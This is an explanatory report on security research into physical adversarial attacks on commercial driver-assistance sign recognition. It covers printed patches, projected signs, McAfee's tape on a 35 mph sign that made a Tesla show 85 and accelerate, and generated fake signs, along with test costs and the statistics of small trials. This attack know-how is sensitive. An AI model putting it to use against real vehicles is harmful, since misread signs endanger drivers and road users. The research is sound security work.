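# Security research on closed commercial driver-assistance systems: what outsiders can and cannot find out

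## What is a closed driver-assistance system, and what can an outsider observe?

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) is a group of car functions that warn, brake, steer or show traffic signs while the driver stays responsible. Many of these functions rely on a camera behind the windscreen and on software that finds lanes, vehicles and signs in its images. The sensors and this software together form the perception system. In a closed system, the manufacturer and its suppliers keep the software, its training data and its internal signals secret. Anyone can still buy or rent the car and drive it past a road sign. Academic security researchers do this to find out whether physical adversarial attacks cause errors in cars on sale. These attacks change the real scene, for example with a printed patch on a sign, and can make image-recognition models err.

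These functions are now common in new cars. MITRE's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024) reports that, among the US makes and models it covers, forward collision warning rose from 12.8% of model year 2015 vehicles to 94% of model year 2023 vehicles. Automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning were also above 90% by 2023. Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds road signs in camera images and shows them to the driver or acts on them. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that 13 of them use a windscreen camera for TSR.

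### Functions and levels

SAE's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). At Level 2, "partial driving automation", the car continuously controls its speed and steering under certain conditions. SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2022), gives free-flowing motorway traffic in fair weather as the typical case. The driver watches the road and the system throughout.

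Level 2 consists mainly of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. SAE leaves automatic emergency braking out of the levels because it acts only when a collision is imminent. It also leaves out systems that only warn or inform, which would seem to include a sign display. SAE excludes lane keeping assistance too, which steers only when the car drifts, but NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer page of the US road-safety agency, gives it as an example of continuous assistance.

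An automation level describes how the car and driver share the work of driving. It doesn't specify the software, which may be very different in two Level 2 cars.

### One stop sign, from camera to dashboard

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes the standard design as a chain of perception, planning and control modules, in which each module uses the previous one's output without checking it.

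The camera's electronics set the exposure and turn raw sensor readings into a colour image, which software crops and scales for the detection model. An outsider can choose the sign, its position and the time of day, and can measure the light, but she does not have access to the resulting image. A second camera on the dashboard can record a similar image, but with a different lens and settings.

The detection model then turns the image into a list of detected objects. Each entry, in the notation of Khan and colleagues, has a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score, such as a rectangle near the right edge of the image, "stop sign" and 0.93. The software normally drops entries that score below some threshold. The dashboard shows none of this, so a tester cannot see when a patch has nearly worked. If a patch lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the car behaves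 as if nothing had happened.

The next step is tracking. Because a single frame is unreliable, a tracker links detections across frames, predicts where the sign should appear next and keeps tracking it even if a few detections are missed. Wang and colleagues note that such trackers typically hold an object for at most three seconds. Some production cars also have a longer memory, called spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign until the car has driven past its position. The driver can't tell the two apart because the icon stays on in both cases.

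The system may also combine the camera with other sources. In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data from several sensors before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the finished results, for instance by treating a camera box and a laser-scanner box as one object if they overlap enough. A digital map could be another source for signs. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found public documents that mention only the camera. This is weak evidence against fusion, because a manual may not list every source the software uses.

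The chain ends with a display or an action by the car, and the display does not show detections as they happen. In the three cars that Wang and colleagues tested with speed limit signs, the new limit appeared only when the car's body was halfway past the sign, however early the camera had detected it. This suits the driver, since the limit applies from the sign onwards, but it hides when the detection took place. Their tests began about 50 metres from the sign at 5 mph. A camera taking 20 frames a second, a common rate, would record some 450 images on that approach, but the tester sees only whether the new limit appears.

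The reasons for a car's control decisions are also hidden from outsiders. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated emergency brake based on published guidelines. The software divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It brakes at 90% of full force once that time falls below v/3.8 seconds, and at full force below v/9.8 seconds, where v is the car's own speed in metres per second. At 50 mph these thresholds are about 5.9 and 2.3 seconds. An observer beside a test track can record when a real car brakes, but not the distance its software estimated or the thresholds its maker chose. The observer also can't easily tell which sensors were responsible, because according to Chen and colleagues, emergency braking relies on the same camera model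 as the other functions in some cars and has separate sensors in others.

| Stage | Result for the stop sign | What an outsider sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | A colour image | The real scene and its lighting | The image itself, exposure, cropping |
| Detection | Box, label, confidence score | Nothing | Per-frame results, scores, threshold, model, training data |
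| Tracking | One sign followed over many frames | Nothing directly | How many detections start a track, how many misses end it |
| Memory | A stored sign | An icon that stays on | When storage began, what clears it |
| Fusion | Agreement or conflict with other sources | Hints in manuals | Which sources count, and how much |
| Display | An icon on the dashboard | The icon and its timing | The rule for showing it |
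| Control | Braking or steering, if the car reacts to signs at all | The car's movement | Planned path, internal estimates, thresholds |
| Software updates | Possibly a different result next month | At most a version number or short release notes | What changed in the model |

The table describes most cars as an ordinary buyer or renter finds them, and it applies only to systems with separate stages. In an end-to-end design, one network instead goes from images to a driving path. openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs in real cars, has a largely end-to-end design, as Chen and colleagues describe. *SoK*, an earlier survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), reported that industry-grade systems predominantly had separate modules and that end-to-end designs served only for demonstration, but that no longer holds. An outsider testing a closed car may not know which design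 it has.

### The vocabulary of attack research

Researchers classify attacks first by what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can run the model and read its parameters and its gradients, the numbers that show how the output would shift if a given pixel changed. If the model detects stop signs, the attacker can calculate how much each part of a patch lowers the confidence score. An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's input, such as a stop sign by the road, and its final output, such as an icon on the dashboard. Khan and colleagues add an intermediate gray-box case, where the attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters.

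Black-box access varies widely. An online image-recognition service might accept thousands of altered stop signs in an afternoon and return a score for each, whereas a car shows only an icon after a drive. Researchers who study cars therefore usually use a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the closed one. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) even describes black-box attacks in general as attacks on a surrogate of the target. A transfer attack is one built on a surrogate and then tried on a different, unseen system. Wang and colleagues used this method when they prepared stop-sign patches on two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and then drove production cars past the patched signs.

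Attacks also differ in their goal. In a hiding attack, the system misses a real object, so the dashboard shows nothing when the car reaches a stop sign. In an appearing attack, the system reports an object that is not there, such as a stop sign on an open road where someone has put up a poster. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) already used both terms for attacks on open object detectors. A third goal is misclassification, where the system mistakes one sign for another, but Wang and colleagues did not cover it.

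Most confusion comes from the word "success", which can refer to the detection model or the whole system. Model-level success is the share of camera frames in which the attack fools the detection model. *Seeing isn't Believing* reports a model-level success rate of up to 92.4% for its attacks. System-level success means that the car's final display or behaviour is wrong when it matters: the stop sign is missing from the dashboard as the car reaches it, or the car drives over the stop line.

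An attack can often fool a detection model without ever causing the car to make a driving error. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both outcomes for the same stop signs. They filmed attacked signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, counted how often open detectors found the sign in each distance band, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2%, but the simulated car never overran the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. It didn't overrun the line under the other attacks they tried either. At middle distances, the detectors still found the sign often enough for the tracker to pick it up while the car could brake in time.

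The 71.2% success rate is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest ones the detector did not find the unaltered sign either. The same calculation on the published detection rates for the clean sign gives a "success" rate of about 66% with no attack at all. The patch did reduce detection from 100% to 58.2% between 5 and 4 metres, but most of the 71.2% reflects the detector's short range.

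Researchers could compare both kinds of success in the simulation because they could inspect every part of it. Much of the literature evaluates attacks only at the model level, and Shen and colleagues, who reviewed 53 papers, called the general lack of system-level evaluation an especially critical gap. Tests on closed cars have the opposite limitation, because they can record only the final result, and researchers still have to define what counts as success. Wang and colleagues count a hiding attack on a stop sign as successful if the display fails to show the sign before the car passes it. For appearing attacks, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a trial as successful if the false sign appears on the dashboard or central screen. Neither criterion requires the car to do anything dangerous. Where sign recognition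 only informs the driver, who can also see the road, a wrong icon affects traffic only if the driver believes it.

### The claim about cost and closed systems

Wang and colleagues write that it is "highly difficult and also too costly" for academics to keep acquiring a substantial number of commercial vehicles for experiments. They add that because the systems in those vehicles are black boxes, it is difficult to analyse the causes of a vulnerability or to evaluate defences. As a substitute, they therefore propose success measures that researchers can calculate on open models, using a formula that includes a behaviour observed in real cars.

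Outsiders face two obstacles, cost and lack of access to the system's internals, and more money would ease only the first. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars. A better-funded group, or several groups that pooled their results, could test forty and learn how widely an attack works. They still couldn't see the system's confidence scores, so they would have to infer from icons and the car's movements why a patch fooled one car but not another. Testing a promising defence would be harder still, because even a researcher who owned all forty cars would have no way to install it in them.

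## What have tests on production cars and commercial units shown?

Security researchers have been driving production cars past altered and false road signs since at least 2019. The early tests each covered one car or one make of camera, and they reported that the attacks worked. A later comparison of four cars found that most attacks had no effect. After that, a test of false signs on two cars reported an effect in nearly every run.

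### Early demonstrations

For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues drove an unnamed car around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. Some of the speed limit signs along the track were ordinary, and others carried grey patterns that a driver might mistake for wear or sun damage. The team, from the automotive security unit of the car electronics maker Harman International, believed this was the first successful attack of its kind on a commercial system. Tencent's Keen Security Lab had already deceived a Tesla's camera functions, but as part of a reverse-engineering project.

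About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on almost every lap, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing daylight. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of the signs that fooled their own models to fool an unknown one. But the printed signs had already passed a strict selection. The team generated about 1,500 candidates, displayed them on a television in front of a camera, and kept those that a separate classifier misread from more than 90% of the positions where it read the original sign correctly. That left roughly 100, from which the team chose by hand which to print. The test is therefore good evidence that screening on open models can find signs that work on a closed car, but it gives no estimate of how often an unscreened sign would work.

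Morgulis and colleagues read the recognition results from the car's internal data network and saw four reactions. The car reported the correct limit, the wrong limit that the researchers had aimed for, or nothing, or its sign recognition froze for about a minute. The researchers counted the wrong limits and the freezes as successes, though they could not explain the freezes because they had access only to the final output. They counted reporting nothing as a failure because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable way to deal with it. Later studies of hiding attacks count the same reaction as a success, and by their rule these laps would have given a success rate above 40%.

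In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested a retrofit unit instead of a car's built-in system. The unit, a Mobileye 630 PRO from a large supplier of driver-assistance cameras, has a windscreen camera and a small display. It warns the driver but does not steer or brake. The researchers fitted one to a Renault Captur, projected speed limit signs onto a white screen, and drove towards the screen at about 25 km/h. They used plain pictures of signs, with no adversarial pattern, and wanted to know which ones the unit would accept.

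A projector can change a sign in seconds, so the team could try many more variants than a team with printed signs. Colour made no difference to the unit, which recognised even a black-and-white version, but it ignored all seven wrong shapes, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. It recognised a sign projected for only a tenth of a second. The team also tried 21 numbers, most of them not real speed limits, and the unit displayed a limit for six. It showed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. That would fit a classifier that has a fixed list of limits and assigns an unlisted number to the entry it most resembles, though an outsider can't rule out other designs.

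To test the effect of daylight, Nassi and colleagues made 20 drives for every hour of the day, a large number for this field. The projected signs worked at all hours but best in the evening and at night. The team also flew a drone with a projector over a city street where the limit was 30 km/h, and the unit in the passing car displayed 90. These results suggest that the 630 PRO could not tell a picture of a sign from a real one. They don't show whether a pattern designed on an open model will transfer to a closed one, because the researchers used no such pattern. The group later studied split-second projected "phantoms" and ways to detect them.

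The security company McAfee tested an older, built-in Mobileye camera. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the company's work on a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both from 2016 and both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The team designed stickers using its own webcam-based classifier and put them on a 35 mph sign, and the car displayed 85. The team then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. The car still displayed 85 when the only alteration left was a strip of black tape, about two inches long, on the 3.

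The tape makes the finding more worrying for road safety, since anyone could apply it, even by accident. But it also weakens the finding as evidence for transfer attacks. If a strip of tape has the same effect as stickers designed on another model, the stickers may have worked for the same simple reason, perhaps because the altered 3 looked more like an 8.

McAfee also found that the wrong limit could change the car's speed. When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, the car adopted the displayed limit as its set speed and began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The testers braked long before it reached that speed. This worked only with the first version of that cruise control function, and Fortune (2020) reported that the driver had to switch the function on in a particular sequence around the altered sign. A McAfee researcher told the magazine that real-world use of the trick was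 "quite improbable" before cars were fully autonomous. The effect of the same misreading by the same camera could therefore range from a wrong icon to a wrong speed, depending on what the carmaker connected to the camera.

McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye about three months or more before publication. Neither expressed plans to fix the existing platform, though Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. In what it called very limited testing, McAfee could not reproduce the error on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera. If that finding holds up, the error affects only one generation of hardware. Cars stay on the road for many years, though, and McAfee noted that a sizeable share of Teslas still had the vulnerable version.

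*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) ends a large study of open models with a road test. The researchers filmed more than 1,000 video clips of altered signs by day and night, and they report success rates above 90% against the open detector YOLO v5 for three of their four kinds of attack. They then drove a new 2021 car, of a make they do not name, past 40 km/h signs. The car could recognise only speed limits and displayed them only after passing the sign. It displayed 40 for an unaltered sign, but not for a sign designed to go undetected or for one designed to be mistaken for a different sign, no matter which.

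Jia and colleagues describe their attack as the first physical attack on a production-grade object detector in a real car, although Morgulis and colleagues had published an attack on a real car three years earlier. The supposed difference is that the earlier team attacked a classifier, which labels an image of a sign, while Jia's team attacked a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. But the software in both cars was closed, so neither team could know how it divided the tasks of finding and labelling signs.

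The last of these early tests, by Sato and colleagues in 2024, was an appearing attack. They used an image generator to make natural-looking pictures that detectors take for stop signs. Wang and colleagues, who include Sato, list the study as one of only two published sign attacks with patches or posters that researchers had also tried on a commercial system, in this case one Tesla model. The other is by Jia and colleagues. Both teams confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on the car only once.

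| Test | Target | Vehicles | Runs | Change to the scene | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | Sign recognition in an unnamed car | 1 | Several laps | Printed speed limit signs with grey patterns | About 40% of printed signs caused a wrong limit or a freeze |
| Nassi and colleagues | Mobileye 630 PRO retrofit unit | 1 | 20 drives for each hour of the day in the daylight test | Projected speed limit signs | Unit displayed projected limits, including 90 on a 30 km/h road |
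| McAfee | Mobileye EyeQ3 camera in Teslas | At least 2, plus one 2020 car with a newer camera | Listed in a separate test matrix | Stickers or tape on a 35 mph sign | Display showed 85 and cruise control accelerated; newer camera unaffected |
| Jia and colleagues | Sign recognition in an unnamed 2021 car | 1 | One per attack | Altered 40 km/h signs | The limit of 40 did not appear |
| Sato and colleagues | One Tesla model | 1 model | One per attack | Generated picture | System reported a sign that was not there |

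A single pass is weak evidence that a hiding attack works. Cars sometimes miss ordinary signs, so a display that stays blank once could reflect either an ordinary miss or the effect of the pattern. A single pass is stronger evidence for an appearing attack, because cars presumably don't often report stop signs on empty roads.

The successes in the table also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the teams chose their own targets and decided which trials to describe. Jia and colleagues, for instance, had developed four kinds of attack but report the car's reaction to only two. The other two had almost failed on open models with a very different architecture from YOLO v5.

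### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such results would hold on cars they had not picked for the purpose. They limited the road test to hiding attacks, which they considered the most damaging to a sign-recognition product, and selected every published one already shown to transfer between models in the physical world. There were three: RP2, which Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated on object detectors in 2018; the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*; and the one by Jia and colleagues.

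None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original authors. They then compared the copies with the originals on the same kind of open model. The copy of RP2 reached 60.5%, against 63.5% in the original paper. The copy of *Seeing isn't Believing* reached 84.5%, against 60.5% in the original, and for Jia and colleagues the two were nearly equal, at 98.7% and 98.8%. Poor copies are therefore an unlikely reason for failures on the cars, though still a possible one, because a copy can match the original on the model it was designed for and still transfer less well to others.

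The attacks were patches on two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The team built each attack twice, once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, because these represent two common detector designs. YOLO v5 is a fast detector that finds and labels objects in one step, while Faster R-CNN first selects candidate regions of the image and then labels them.

The four cars were among these five: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and a Hyundai Tucson from 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper calls the cars C1 to C4 and does not reveal which of the five is missing or which car gave which result. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits, and C2 recognised both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, each tested with three attacks and two surrogate models. The team drove each of the 30 combinations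 three times, for a total of 90 runs, and did 15 more runs with unaltered signs.

All the runs took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of an otherwise empty parking structure, with a light meter to keep conditions similar. The cars displayed the sign in all 15 runs with unaltered signs. With this baseline, which most of the early demonstrations lack, a blank display is much less likely to be an ordinary failure to detect the sign.

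| Attack | Surrogate model | Transfer rate in the original paper | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, limit | C3, limit | C4, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
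| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 in none, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were on stop signs and on C2. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

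The original transfer rates were a poor guide to results on the road. The attack by Jia and colleagues had by far the highest rate on open models and was the only one of the three with a claimed success on a real car, but it failed in all 30 runs. RP2 had the lowest rate, but when built on Faster R-CNN it made the stop sign vanish from C2's display every time. It had no effect when built on YOLO v5. *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only when built on YOLO v5. A team with only one surrogate model would have found one of the two weaknesses and missed the other, and could not have known in advance which model to choose.

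Wang and colleagues conclude that the sign recognition in some commercial cars can be much more vulnerable than academic models. This is right for the two successful patches, which worked on C2 in all three runs but had transferred to other academic models less than half of the time. It is less clear for the car as a whole. C2 failed in a third of the six stop-sign combinations, below the 51.6% average for academic models, and never failed on speed-limit signs. It is safest to say that C2 had a serious weakness against particular patches on one type of sign.

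The 51.6% and 6.67% figures are also hard to compare, because the first is model-level success and the second is system-level success. If a patch hides a stop sign in half of the frames, the original papers would report about 50% success, but a car that stores any clear detection would still show the sign on every run. So a large part of the drop could come from the stricter measure, even if the software in these cars were no more robust than an open model.

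To check whether cars store signs this way, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, while C1 had lost it every time. Wang and colleagues consider this spatial memorization a major factor behind the low success rate.

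Memory of previously detected signs can't be the only reason attacks fail. C1 had no such memory, so it should have been the easiest target, but all six stop-sign attacks on it failed. C2 had this memory, and two of the six attacks worked. Those two patches must have prevented a usable detection throughout the approach, three times in a row.

The low speed probably made the attacks less likely to succeed too. At 25 mph instead of 5, a car's camera would take only a fifth as many images on the approach. A hiding attack that fails on the parking roof because the camera got one good view might succeed on a street. Motion blur and camera shake at higher speeds could also help or hinder an attack. Morgulis and colleagues tested at road speeds, but they used misreading attacks on one unnamed car, so their results don't help much in judging the effect of speed here.

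Wang and colleagues estimate that their result represents at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divide the sales of all five candidate brands by an upper limit of 13.3 million equipped cars. But they tested only four of the five brands, which by their own sales figures account for between about 19% and 30% of that total, depending on which brand is missing. The estimate also treats every car of a brand as equivalent to the one model tested, when two cars from the same maker may well have different cameras and software. "At least" a third therefore seems too generous, although the test covers far more of the market than any of the early ones did.

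The overall success rate of 6.67% also depends on the mix of signs. For stop signs, 2 of 12 combinations succeeded (17%), compared with 0 of 18 for speed limits. A different set of four cars, with more stop-sign functions among them, could easily have given a rate two or three times as high, or zero. The overall rate describes this test and is not an estimate of the risk to a typical car. It is more informative that the failures were consistent across all four cars, while the successes occurred in only one function of one car.

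### False signs on two more cars

The four-car test did not include appearing attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a November 2025 paper by Ma, Wang and colleagues, presents one called DiffSign and reports tests of it on two commercial cars. Two of its authors, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had also worked on the four-car test.

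DiffSign uses a text-to-image generator to produce pictures that resemble graffiti, logos or street art but that detectors identify as a particular traffic sign. If people also took the pictures for signs, they would simply be fake signs, so Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real sign in the image. For a genuine sign, 90% said yes, compared with 21% for the DiffSign pictures. On open models, the attack succeeded in 83.3% of cases on average across different distances, angles and light conditions.

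For the road test, the researchers put up pictures meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. They concentrated on speed limits because one of the two cars could not recognise stop signs. They placed the pictures straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past each ten times on a sunny afternoon, while an experimenter in the back seat watched the dashboard and the central screen. After every run they moved the car away from the site and made sure its sign memory was clear, a precaution taken from the four-car study, so that one success could not carry over into the next run. The false signs appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

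Ma and colleagues report ten runs "for each scenario" but give no total, so the number of runs behind the 97% figure has to be inferred. Two scenarios, one for each car, would make 20 runs, and the result could be 95% or 100% but not 97%. If each car had faced one type of sign in two positions, there would have been 40 runs, and a single failure would give 97.5%, which normally rounds up to 98%. Three scenarios fit better, for example the speed limit sign tested on both cars and the children's crossing sign on one of them. One failure in those 30 runs would give 96.7%. Testing the same three pairs with two sign positions each would make 60 runs, and two failures would again give 96.7%. The total was therefore most likely between 30 and 60 runs, with one or two failures.

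Whatever the exact number, this is a strong result for the two cars, but it is less clear how much of it is due to DiffSign. The paper describes no runs in which the same cars drove past an older appearing attack or a crude imitation of a sign. On open detectors, DiffSign averaged 82.7% for stop signs, against 17.0% for the older appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, but the four-car test had shown that such rankings can carry over badly to real cars. The Mobileye unit in the *MobilBye* tests accepted signs in the wrong colours and with impossible numbers. If the two cars accepted signs as readily, they might have displayed a limit for many vaguely sign-like pictures. A few runs with simple control pictures would have settled this.

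Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two commercial systems and two types of sign may be too few to generalise from. They also write that nobody yet understands well why images from text-to-image generators transfer so readily between models.

### Why the two results can both be right

The success rates of 6.67% on four cars and 97% on two need not conflict, because the tests differed in nearly everything that could affect the outcome. The patches on the parking roof came from methods published between 2018 and 2022, while the false signs came from a newer method. The speed limits were in miles per hour in one test and kilometres per hour in the other, so the cars may have run software for different markets. Most importantly, one test used hiding attacks and the other used appearing attacks.

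That last difference would matter even if the cars and the image-making methods were identical. In a car that stores signs, a hiding attack has to prevent every detection that could be stored on the way to the sign, whereas an appearing attack needs to cause only one. At night, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign fooled an open detector in only 47.8% of frames. They argue that a car with spatial memorization would still display the sign, because it would detect it at least once during the approach. This is plausible, but they drove the two cars only in daylight.

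So there is no general answer to whether academic attacks work on commercial cars. C2's missing stop signs and the false limits on the two later cars refute the claim that production systems are safe from them. But in 84 runs on the parking roof, published attacks changed nothing on the display, although all of them had been shown to transfer between open models. Predicting the outcome for a particular car requires knowing at least the type of sign and whether the attacker wants to hide it or fake it. Even that is not enough, because C1 and C2 reacted differently to the same patches on the same stop sign.

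The consequences are also more limited than the success rates may suggest, since both recent road tests recorded only missing or wrong icons. Ma and colleagues found that DiffSign caused unnecessary emergency stops in every trial, but those trials were in a simulator. McAfee's test of a 2016 Tesla is still the clearest case of a commercial car changing its speed because of an altered sign.

The most useful next experiment would be to try hiding and appearing attacks on the same cars under the same conditions, which neither team did. Readers can't make that comparison from the two papers either, because they can't tell whether any model was in both tests. Ma and colleagues hide the brands of their two cars, and Wang and colleagues hide the labels of their four.

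## What does a field test cost, how much does it prove, and can others repeat it?

A test of hiding and appearing attacks on the same cars would need vehicles, a safe place to drive them and many hours of similar weather. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure for their four-car test in enough detail to work out the time per run, which gives an idea of the effort.

### Three minutes per run

The team borrowed or rented the cars and drove them at 5 mph across the roof of an empty parking structure, changing the signs by hand. For a car that recognised both stop signs and speed limits, they needed 14 signs, seven of each type, with patches on six of the seven. Three runs past each sign took over two hours, or about three minutes per run.

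The car spends little of that time approaching the sign, since at 5 mph it covers the last 50 metres in about 22 seconds. The rest goes into changing signs, driving back to the start and, in a car with spatial memorization, making sure it no longer stores the sign from the previous run. A quicker way of changing signs could therefore save far more time than driving faster.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours. At their own pace, a car tested with 14 signs would need 420 runs and about 20 hours. Ten hours would be enough for a car that recognises only one type of sign, because it needs only seven signs. Either way, the light would change long before the runs were finished. The team drove only between 1 pm and 4 pm and kept the measured light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. That leaves at most three usable hours on a clear day, so 20 hours of driving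 would take seven such afternoons.

If the team spreads the runs over several days, the weather may change and the car may receive a software update. The team would have to repeat some runs with unaltered signs every day to check that the car still behaves as before.

Tests on open models have no such limits. Ma and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 simulated scenes with random sizes, angles and backgrounds in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Driving one car past one sign 1,000 times on the parking roof would take about 48 hours. Designing one of their false signs took 27 minutes on one graphics processor, while driving past it 30 times would take almost an hour and a half.

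### What renting, buying and track hire cost

Rental is by far the cheapest way to get a car. In its *Survey* (2026), the price-comparison site CheapCarRental.com found that the cheapest available car at 100 US airports averaged $82.90 a day for summer 2026. A researcher would usually pay more because she needs a particular model with a working sign display, and rental companies tend to promise only a size class.

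Buying a car costs several hundred times as much as renting one for a day. Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Prices Trend Higher in July as Incentives Decline* (2026) reports that US buyers paid an average of $27,904 for a new compact car in July 2026, which would cover 337 days at the survey's rental rate. Jalopnik's *Average New Car Price Hits New Record High* (2026) gives a list price of almost $25,000 for the most basic 2027 Nissan Sentra. Motor1's *Average New Car Prices Just Hit Another Record* (2026) gives an average of $54,194 for a Tesla, though that includes expensive pickups. Using average small-SUV prices for the Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, four of the five candidate models (those two, the Sentra and a Tesla) would cost just under $150,000 new. The team could recover part of that by reselling them.

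The parking roof may have cost little or nothing, but it limits speed, and a proper test track is expensive. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, other universities have paid $4,506 for a day or $2,253 for half a day since November 2025, and non-member companies pay almost twice as much (Mcity, *How to schedule time on the test track*). The full-day rate for outside universities was $3,127 in Mcity (2022), so it rose by 44% in three years. A university must also sign a track agreement and provide a certificate of liability insurance before booking.

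Renting a racetrack may not be cheaper. High Plains Raceway's *2026 Track Rental Rates* (2026) lists a base rate of $5,500 for a private weekday rental. The renter also needs liability insurance, for which the track suggests budgeting $1,300 a day, and an ambulance at $135 an hour.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rental, cheapest car, summer 2026 | $82.90 a day | *Survey* |
| New compact car, July 2026 | $27,904 | Kelley Blue Book |
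| New compact SUV, July 2026 | $37,745 | Kelley Blue Book |
| Test track, outside university | $2,253 a half day | Mcity |
| Driver at the test track | $85 an hour | Mcity |
| Racetrack with insurance, weekday | About $6,800 a day, plus ambulance | High Plains Raceway |

These prices give a rough budget for repeating the four-car test with 30 runs per sign instead of three. The original had 105 runs, including those with unaltered signs, so the larger test would have 1,050. At the same pace, that would take 50 hours, or 17 afternoons. Renting a car for 17 days at the survey's rate would cost about $1,400, and hiring a driver at Mcity's rate would cost about $4,250. Seventeen half days on the track would add $38,000. The total is therefore about $6,000 on a free parking roof or $44,000 at Mcity, excluding wages for the people who change the signs and watch the display.

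A university group would struggle to keep buying cars, but it could rent many for the price of one. Once a rented car has gone back, however, the team can't easily get the same vehicle again to check a surprising result, and the next car of that model may have different software.

Weather is harder to budget for. Mcity requires at least three business days' notice to cancel a booking of up to three days without risking a charge, and three weeks' notice for four or more consecutive days. A team that needs clear afternoons must therefore commit before it has a reliable forecast. Tests on the roof of a parking structure are easier to reschedule, which may matter as much as the price.

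Nassi and colleagues avoided much of this expense by testing a retrofit camera unit, which they could fit to whatever car they had. But their results apply to that unit, and a camera built in by a carmaker may behave differently.

### What three runs can prove

Wang and colleagues write that they can't calculate statistical significance when every run for a sign gives the same result. This is true of methods that need variation in the results, such as the t-test, but exact binomial confidence limits can be calculated without it.

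Suppose a patch has the same chance of fooling the car on every run, and one run doesn't affect the next. If that chance is 63%, the patch fails on 37% of runs, and the chance of three failures in a row is 0.37³, or about 5%. Three failures therefore rule out success rates above 63% at 95% confidence, but no lower rates. By the same calculation, three successes rule out only rates below 37%.

The table lists these one-sided 95% limits for several numbers of runs, and how long those runs would take for one sign on one car at the pace of the four-car test.

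| Runs | Time | If every run fails, the true success rate is | If every run succeeds, the true success rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 minutes | at most 63% | at least 37% |
| 10 | 29 minutes | at most 26% | at least 74% |
| 30 | 1 hour 26 minutes | at most 10% | at least 90% |
| 59 | 2 hours 49 minutes | at most 5% | at least 95% |

In one good afternoon, a team can either drive one car past 14 signs three times each and learn a little about all of them, or drive it past one sign 59 times and show that a patch almost never works.

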